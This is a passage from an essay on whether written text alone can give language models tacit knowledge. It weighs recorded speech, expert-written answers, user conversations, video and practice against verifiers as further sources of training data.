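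Recorded speech would let a model learn from conversations such as those among the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in that community to learn as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as he does, and they insist that learning from talk takes structured contact with a group rather than a haphazard collection of recordings. They also worry that if developers fed in speech from everywhere, nobody could control it as expert groups control who joins their discussions. If transcripts are enough, that supports the premise that language carries tacit knowledge, though existing text does not contain all of it. If a model needs the recording to detect the sarcasm in "I love broccoli", even a perfect transcript omits information the model needs.

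Experts can also write more. Developers already pay them to write good answers to questions, then train models on those answers. This approach comes closest to supporting the view that text can be enough, because it adds only text. Experts can also show their judgement in an answer without stating the rule behind it. LeCun and Manyika discuss the cost of this approach. LeCun argues that people might ask endless questions, and that a system can look clever on common ones but stupid when they are slightly changed. That is a serious problem if the model learns each answer separately, but less so if it learns how the experts think. Either way, developers would have no reason to pay for this writing if the corpus already contained what it adds.

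Users supply missing knowledge too. A technician who tells a chat system that her laser fails whenever she mounts the capacitor on the bench is writing down something that may never have appeared in print. The system can use this at once, but it can't use it to help the next technician unless the developer later trains on the conversation. Like commissioned writing, this adds to the written record and is needed only because the record was incomplete. Users also report only what they notice and think worth typing, and the builders who stood their capacitors on the bench in 1971 had no reason to mention it.

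Video shows what writers leave out without anyone having to describe it, so training on video doesn't depend on the claim that text carries tacit knowledge. It might help most with physical common sense and with skills that people learn by watching. LeCun says that AMI Labs' video models can already detect physically impossible events, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He was describing his own company's work, and detecting that a ball has passed through a wall falls far short of knowing how to catch one.

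To train a system by practice is also to accept that it needs sources besides written text, even when it practises entirely in symbols. A model that writes programs and runs them learns from what the computer does, which may be something no programmer has written about. Practice can therefore take a system beyond the written record as well as fill gaps in it. But it requires a way to tell success from failure. A computer can run a program, and a proof checker can reject a bad step. Only people who share the custom can say whether a greeting or a story was right, so a model could practise these only with members of the community who were willing to correct it.
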